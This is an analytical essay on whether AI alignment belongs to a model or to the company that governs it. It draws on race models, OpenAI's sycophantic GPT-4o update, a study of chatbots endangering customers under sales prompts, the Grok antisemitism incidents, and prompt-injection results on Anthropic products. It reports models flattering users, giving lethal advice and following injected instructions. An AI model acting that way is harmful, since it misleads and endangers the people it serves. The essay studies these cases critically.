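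Other models replace the single choice of safety level with a series of choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams sell AI products as the race goes on. Those that skip precautions in a round risk being found out and losing their income for that round, in which case the careful teams share the market. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares how people and language models play such a game, a company always earns more in any one round by being unsafe, but each unsafe choice adds to its own risk of failure later. In both games, carelessness can hurt the careless company in particular, whereas in the 2013 model a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

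*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Instead of racing, firms can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

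A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β, and if both pace, at rate g(α − β). Joint racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the risk, and two firms that start level can't keep pacing forever.
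- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both would be better off pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Pacing can last, but constant racing by both firms can't.

For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.9 falls between them, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

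Fudenberg and Koh also found that if firms can hide their newest models for a while, one can secretly race and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, pacing may then survive only if the delay is short. In the 2013 model, the teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to enforce restraint. The 2013 result is therefore weak evidence against requiring companies to be open about their models.

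In the newer model, firms can go too fast, but unlike in the older one, they can't choose to spend less on testing. This is because safety knowledge advances at a speed they can't affect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate at which safety improves, and lists letting firms choose their safety investment as a natural extension.

### Why safety and the race must be separate

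Armstrong and colleagues could discover that racing lowers safety only because they defined the two separately. The number of teams and their enmity (e) describe the race, while s is the level of safety a team chooses. They defined s without reference to rivals, so the result could have been different. For example, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 race and still choose full safety.

If we instead defined an aligned AI as one whose developer is not racing, both of those careful teams would have misaligned AIs, however the AIs behaved. "Racing lowers alignment" would then be true by definition, and no study of AI companies could provide evidence against it.

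*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as a variable, τ, and concludes that rival powers will push it down to the lowest workable level. The argument relies on the explicit condition that more alignment slows the growth of capability, which researchers could test. If τ included the absence of racing, part of the conclusion would be true by definition.

In the 2013 model, the same number, s, stands for the precautions a team takes and for the probability that its AI is safe. This doesn't support the constitutive claim, because the precautions don't determine whether a particular AI is safe. If many winning teams each chose s = 0.5, about half of their AIs would cause disasters, although the teams all took the same precautions. The model also assumes that precautions make disaster less likely, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

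A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that a definition may include one aspect of governance and leave out the rest. Sparkling wine is champagne only if it comes from the Champagne region, but whether a hot summer improves champagne is still a factual question. Similarly, alignment might require that outsiders can inspect the developer, while the number of rivals and the length of testing are only causes of alignment or misalignment. Researchers could then discover that racing lowers alignment, for instance because hurried testing misses more faults.

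This is a good reply to the objection that the constitutive claim makes all research on racing trivial. But a defender of the claim has to say which aspect of governance belongs in the definition of alignment, and can't then present that aspect's effect on alignment as a discovery. For example, if inspection is part of alignment, a finding that companies open to inspection have more aligned models is unsurprising.

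### Evidence that laboratories race

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had also become less thorough.

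This fits the model's prediction that competition reduces precautions. But the report relies on unnamed sources and covers only one company, and the strength of its rivals was not the only thing that changed for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. The causal claim also requires that shorter tests led to worse behavior, and the report does not establish this for any particular AI model.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. It describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Shantanu Jain of OpenAI nearly restated the race model when he wrote that going as fast as possible is by default in the interest of each company and country, even if it isn't in humanity's (The Indian Express, *OpenAI,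 Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). His colleague Leo Gao said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

The signatories disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement asks for the ability to slow down and doesn't call for a pause. Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

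That September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. Amodei wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. He proposed first giving outside evaluators employee-level access, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman said OpenAI, which he runs, would also bring in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

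These people know the pressures inside their companies, but they also have their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to be wary of letting Anthropic set the pace, but a weaker reason to doubt that the companies are racing, because employees of its competitors describe the same pressure.

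In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. Training changes the model, while holding it back protects the public from a misaligned model without making it aligned.

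Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The evidence is his own account of his company. But if he is right, some precautions help a company compete by attracting staff, whereas in the 2013 model every precaution makes a team less likely to win. Competition would then push companies to adopt those precautions, and the effect of racing on safety would depend on which precautions make a company less competitive on balance.

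## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI explained how the fault arose in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and at greater length three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

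### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI's models first learn from a very large body of text and then from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may reward correct answers, another safe ones, and a third answers that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

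The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new reward signal can make a model more flattering even if the old signal is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the candid answer scores higher, 7.6 to 5.8. If the primary signal's share falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

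OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

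### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

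OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though the team could have discussed the problem without formally objecting to the launch. Either way, OpenAI had a warning, but its release process had no sycophancy test to check it against. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

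The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it had some of the same problem. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the Times counts the restored version among them.

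Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. In its first post it had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily.

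### What a slower or better governed company would have changed

The new reward signal helped make the model, HH, sycophantic, and OpenAI's decision to release it exposed the public to that sycophancy. HH would have been just as sycophantic if OpenAI had kept it in the laboratory, but it would have flattered only a few testers. The release decision therefore explains much of the harm but none of HH's misalignment.

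A slower company might have made the same mistake in training. OpenAI tested the combined update, but not for sycophancy, and more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. Better governance could have helped OpenAI catch the mistake. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and it could have enforced that rule with a test like the one its competitor Anthropic had developed in 2022.

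Better checks on the reward signal might still have left a fairly sycophantic model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, for nine comparisons in total. Before any training on preferred and rejected answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterward. That training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

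OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because it addresses why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the last, not why the model flattered people at all. The three models are much smaller than leading systems, and none of them was trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Yang and colleagues add that larger models wrote many of the example answers in the earlier stage, so those models' preference training may have had an indirect effect. But the result fits Altman's complaint about the earlier updates. If OpenAI hadn't added the new signal, GPT-4o would probably have kept flattering users as it already did, without the sudden increase.

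Better governance would probably have made more difference at the release stage. Some testers had noticed a problem in time, but they had no power to stop the launch on their judgment alone. A rule like the one OpenAI adopted afterwards could have kept HH from the public without any new research. Extra time would have helped less, unless OpenAI had used it to measure something else. The trial users liked HH, so a longer trial with the same measures might have strengthened the case for releasing it. Asking people months later whether the advice had been good might have given OpenAI a reason not to release it.

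The evidence that commercial goals influenced the release is fairly strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The evidence that competition influenced it is weaker because it comes from six months after the update. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

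### Sun's claim that the model was not the problem

The writer Jasmine Sun, on her site jasmi.news, agreed that the sycophancy was an alignment problem, "but not at the model level". OpenAI soon made GPT-4o less sycophantic, which suggested to her that the company did not lack technical control. She placed the misalignment between safety and product goals inside the company, and between what users say they want from AI and what they reward with a thumbs-up.

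There is a good case for her reading. She uses Christiano's definition of intent alignment and observes that in practice the person whose wishes count is usually the developer. OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, chose the version that brought users back, and got a model that pleased them. Judged by that target, HH was a predictable success. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a study published in Science in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they had been right. If a company trains for approval, a more precise training method will produce a model that flatters more reliably. Improving the technology would then make the problem worse, and only the company could fix it, by choosing a different goal.

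The reply is that the released model flattered people whoever owned it. Suppose OpenAI had given HH, with the same instructions and tools, to a charity with no investors and a cautious board, and the charity had adopted the same Model Spec. HH would still have told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. In either organization, HH is misaligned when judged by the Model Spec but does well when judged by how often users come back. The verdict depends on the target rather than the owner, as it did for the tutoring model that an investor bought.

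The rollback is a real case of the opposite change. Between Sunday and Tuesday, OpenAI replaced the model while its owners, executives and competitors stayed the same, and the flattery decreased. Sun is right that the quick repair shows OpenAI had technical control, but OpenAI made the repair by changing the model's instructions and then the model itself.

Half of her diagnosis also has little to do with companies. People who want honest criticism but enjoy praise have this conflict whoever provides the chatbot, and a charity that trained its model on thumbs-up data could run into the same trouble. The other half concerns OpenAI, which wanted a model that followed the Model Spec and one that users would return to. HH served the second goal at the expense of the first. "What the developer wants" therefore had no single answer, and someone at OpenAI had to decide which goal came first. Making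 that decision is part of setting the target for the model, but it doesn't make the company part of what alignment means.

Sun's larger worry is that companies will learn to control their models and then use that control for profit at the public's expense. This could happen even if everything in the reply is correct. The worry is a reason to govern companies well, and it depends on the claim that institutions cause misalignment.

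### Sycophancy in current chatbots

"Not at the model level" could also mean that the fault lies in the product, which includes the system prompt and other features a company builds around its model. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested how much the product matters. They sent the same prompts to four chatbots through their ordinary websites and through the API, the connection programmers use to reach a model from their own software. The company usually adds fewer instructions when a model is used through the API.

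The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of the posts, the forum had decided that the writer was at fault. Klem and Peters recorded whether the chatbot validated the writer anyway, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's framing of events. They also took 1,000 other conflicts and presented each from both sides. If the chatbot told both parties that they were not at fault, it counted as morally sycophantic. These are the rates across all four measures:

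| Chatbot | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic on their websites than through the API. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the websites caused the differences. They also warn that validation and gentle criticism are sometimes appropriate, so not every response counted in these percentages is a fault. A version of GPT-4o scored the first three measures, and human annotators checked a sample.

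The differences are large enough that "is this model sycophantic?" can have one answer for the model programmers access and another for the product most people use. This slightly supports Sun's position, since part of the fault may lie outside the model. But an exact copy of the ChatGPT website would give the same answers as the original even if a different company ran it.

Open flattery has decreased since GPT-4o. Klem and Peters report that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured overt praise in long conversations and found an average intensity of 1.66 for GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 0.78 for GPT-5. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that officials had found the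 model's potential for harm hard to contain, and that it had also helped greatly increase daily users.

Judging by the table, subtler forms of sycophancy are still common, and OpenAI is still working to reduce overt flattery. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "excessively flattering language", mostly for free users, according to Tom's Guide. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it hid features that make ChatGPT flatter users to keep them on the site. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

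### When the instructions are to sell

Petrova and Burden studied what happens when a business tells a chatbot to put sales first (*The Missing Red Line*, 2026). They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the most profitable products carried the greatest risk of harm to the customer, and the system prompt listed the profit on each product. One scenario involved a shop selling supplements that can interact with medicines.

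They ran every scenario at five levels of pressure. At the lowest, the system prompt described a neutral assistant with no commercial goal. The middle levels mentioned sales targets and then told the model to maximize revenue. At the highest, the prompt made revenue "the only metric" and told the model to leave out any warning that might make a customer hesitate. One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the chatbot protected the customer) to 10 (it fully complied with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures. At the highest level of pressure, the eight models failed at these rates:

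| Model | All scenarios | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended cleaning a bathroom with a mixture of bleach, ammonia and acid, after noting in its reasoning that the product could be lethal. The title refers to the finding that no model became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew more serious; five of the eight became less careful.

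Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and also got the best score, an obvious reason to suspect bias. To check, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score a set of related conversations, and both rated Claude models above the others by about the same margin as Claude did. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's. The paper is less careful about its totals, giving over 350 catastrophic conversations in one place and 500 in another. Sales pressure can't explain every failure, because Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan to deceive their parents about a trip to Syria even when it had a neutral prompt that put customer safety first.

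Petrova and Burden's results support the claim that commercial instructions can make an existing model mislead and endanger the people it is talking to. The experiment applied five levels of pressure by changing the instructions given to finished models. In ordinary use, those instructions come from the business deploying the model, such as the supplement shop. Each model and the company that trained it stayed the same at every level, so the experiment did not test whether competition makes AI companies build worse models. A reader could easily cite the paper as evidence for that because of its subtitle, *How Commercial Pressure Erodes AI Safety Boundaries*.

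Given the same instructions, models failed at rates from 0% to 41%, most likely because their developers trained them differently. But the study did not measure how much pressure each developer was under or how well each developer was run. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models failed least often, compete with each other for customers.

The GPT-4o episode is closer to the claim about developers. Nobody instructed the model to flatter anyone, and the company's interest in pleasing users had shaped it through training. But this is one update at one company, and a stronger test would be to follow several companies over time and check whether their models became more sycophantic after the companies raised their growth targets.

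## Changing the company or changing the product: Claude in 2026 and Grok in 2025

OpenAI's goals, its model and its release process all contributed to the GPT-4o episode, and their effects are hard to separate. Two other cases come closer to the same-model test, in which only the governance changes. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy while Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released earlier that month, was in use. Nearly the opposite happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where staff twice changed the chatbot Grok's instructions while the company kept the same owner.

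### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary plan, made up of conditional promises, for preventing AI catastrophes. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better before going further. In May 2025, Anthropic activated protections it calls ASL-3, including classifiers, programs that scan a conversation and block dangerous material.

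The older policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the 2024 edition in its changelog as keeping the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states.

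Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were as good.

Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is close to that of the 2013 race model, in which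 precautions slow a team down.

Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adds other reasons. Tests often couldn't show definitively whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy. If declaring that a model has passed a threshold can force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare it.

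Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, a director at METR, which evaluates AI models, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a firm line can talk itself into one small risk after another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

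### Did Opus 4.6 become less aligned?

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 19 days before the new policy took effect. It announced no model changes with the policy, and Williams and Freund found that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguards. As far as the public record shows, Opus 4.6 was the same model with the same protections on 25 February as on 23 February.

If a model is aligned only when its developer has promised to pause if safeguards are inadequate, then Opus 4.6 stopped being aligned on 24 February, although none of its answers changed. The causal claim doesn't imply this, but it does give a reason to expect less of the models Anthropic trained afterwards, because the company might now release a model it would previously have held back.

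Version 3.0 also added some governance. Anthropic now has to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, and to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund say no other leading AI company explains such decisions in a structured way, though they point out that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. If alignment requires that outsiders can inspect the developer, rather than that the developer pledges to pause, then Opus 4.6 became slightly more aligned on the day Anthropic dropped the pledge. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July, and anyone defending the constitutive claim would have to read each one to find out whether the model's alignment had changed again. The claim that governance is part of alignment is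 consistent, but nobody can use it to judge Opus 4.6 without specifying which part of governance counts.

A defender could answer that only a document changed. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy he helped write, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote of the old policy. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was already relying mostly on its own judgment when it released Opus 4.6. If they are right, Anthropic's real governance was much the same before and after 24 February, and the case is a poor test. But the same question would come up if its real governance did change overnight, for instance if it dismissed everyone with the power to stop a release, because Opus 4.6 would still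 give the same answers the next morning.

The defender's best reply is that only the governance under which the developer made the model counts. On Ramsey's account of knowledge, a traveller who learned the time of a train from a timetable doesn't lose that knowledge by becoming careless later. Similarly, Anthropic trained and released Opus 4.6 under the old policy, so nothing the company did on 24 February could make the model less aligned. The reply avoids the strange result, but it also means that a reckless company could buy a well-made model without affecting the model's alignment. Many people who want governance in the definition worry about that sort of change in control. The defender also still has to explain why two identical models should get different verdicts because of their histories.

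### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok replies to posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. On 14 May 2025 it began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever they had asked. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes users who got such replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When people complained, Grok apologized and then often returned to the conspiracy theory.

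xAI's explanation was that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* reported. An employee had got around the company's review of prompt changes, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, but xAI did not disclose who it was. The episode lasted a few hours, by the account in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and xAI restored the earlier prompt.

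On 15 May, however, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

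Another failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that prepared material for Grok and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". US lawmakers wrote in a letter to Musk that it had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

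xAI stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported. Musk gave a different impression on 12 July. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

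Both statements could be true, because the old instructions may have set off the behaviour while the model's training made it possible. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave a similar explanation in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that developers first train such models on unfiltered material from the internet, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it. A model with different training might have responded less badly to the same instructions, just as the models in Petrova and Burden's experiment responded very differently to the same sales prompt. xAI's account identifies what changed in July, but it doesn't rule out the model's training as a contributing cause.

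The two incidents are good evidence for the causal claim. In May, weak controls let one employee change what Grok told the public. The reforms that followed didn't prevent the July failure, whether because xAI hadn't finished introducing them or because they didn't cover that part of the code. In both months, though, poor governance affected Grok's answers through changes to its instructions.

Whether Grok was misaligned in the May incident also depends on what it was supposed to be aligned with. It was following its instructions, crudely, so it was aligned with the employee who wrote them but misaligned with xAI's stated policies. The Decoder doubted that those policies expressed what Musk, the company's owner, wanted, because he had often promoted the same claims about South Africa.

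### Does standing control make xAI part of Grok?

xAI can change Grok at any time. That gives the company a closer connection to its chatbot than Anthropic's pledge had to Opus 4.6, and anyone who thinks continuous two-way causation can amount to constitution might count xAI and Grok as one system. The alternative is that xAI is a cause that is always present.

A driving instructor in a car with dual controls can brake at any moment, but as long as they leave the pedals alone, the learner is driving. If the instructor brakes, that helps explain why the car stopped safely, but it doesn't make the learner any more skilled. For most of the 16 hours in July, xAI was like an instructor who hadn't touched the pedals. The model and its instructions produced the posts, and nobody at the company had to approve each one.

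The monitoring team is a harder case because its effects add up over time. Suppose two chatbots receive the same faulty instructions, and one company notices after an hour while the other takes 16. The chatbots behave identically for the first hour, but one does far more harm over the day, so the speed of the response matters to how each service performed that day.

Someone could work out how each chatbot behaved that day from a minute-by-minute record alone, if it showed which model, instructions and filters were running and when the chatbot was switched off. The monitoring team helps explain why the record looks as it does, so on this description it is a cause of that behaviour.

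There is still a good reason to count the team as part of an ongoing service. A newspaper deciding whether to rely on Grok for a year would want to know how the team will deal with faults that nobody has found yet, and it can't learn that from today's system prompt. The service it is assessing includes the people who keep it working, but as with the hospital's pharmacist, that doesn't make them part of the model.

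xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic "to align itself with the company". Musk's opinions therefore affected Grok's answers as it gave them, much as Otto's notebook affected where he walked. If Musk had publicly changed his mind, Grok might have changed its answer without anyone at xAI modifying the model. But Grok depended here on Musk's published opinions, not on how xAI makes or checks its decisions, just as a chatbot that took its opinions from a newspaper would depend on the newspaper. xAI treated the behaviour as a fault and adjusted the prompts.

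### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 is open to the public. Its classifiers screen for risky requests, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted.

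Anthropic's alignment tests mostly examined Mythos 5.1 itself, with a variety of instructions and tools, rather than the apps that customers use. The company treated an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same way. In *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, it reported Mythos 5's result and inferred that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the two shared an underlying model. Anthropic therefore normally treats alignment as a property of the model.

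When Anthropic did test the newer pair as products, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models, which are older, answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that the older models may be less able to help someone do harm. A safeguard can therefore make a product safer while lowering its alignment score, so a company's safety measures do not show how aligned its products are.

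Tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI reads, produced a much larger difference. In one set of coding tasks, a strong automated attacker succeeded 56.9% of the time against Fable 5.1, but never through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Every success came through a fallback model. Fable 5.1 may not have resisted all the other requests, because the classifiers decided which ones it answered, and those may have been easier. With an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material, the attacker's success rate against the product fell to 12.8%.

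Anthropic made both products under the same policies and with the same competitors, so its governance can't explain the difference in their scores. The difference comes from the classifiers Anthropic placed around the model, which are part of the product. As in Klem and Peters's comparison of chatbot websites with the API, the model and the product can get different verdicts.

### Which parts of governance could count

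Anthropic says it developed its classifiers partly to comply with its old scaling policy. The policy was therefore one cause of the classifiers, which are now part of the product. The classifiers kept working after Anthropic dropped the pledge in February, but switching them off would have changed the product immediately.

One way to tell whether something is part of a product or a cause of it is to ask whether another company could copy that thing and get the same answers from the same model. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so anyone can copy it. Copying the prompt may not be enough, because The Decoder reports that some of Grok's answers about Musk and Donald Trump had softened by April 2025 although, according to xAI, the prompt hadn't changed. But a company that obtained everything xAI runs could reproduce Grok without adopting xAI's rules for reviewing code.

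| Feature | Does it affect the answer a user gets now? | What it could be part of |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt | Yes | The product |
| Fable 5.1's classifiers and fallback models | Yes | The product |
| Anthropic's vetting of Mythos 5.1 customers | No, it affects who can ask | The service |
| xAI's monitoring team | Only if it steps in | The service |
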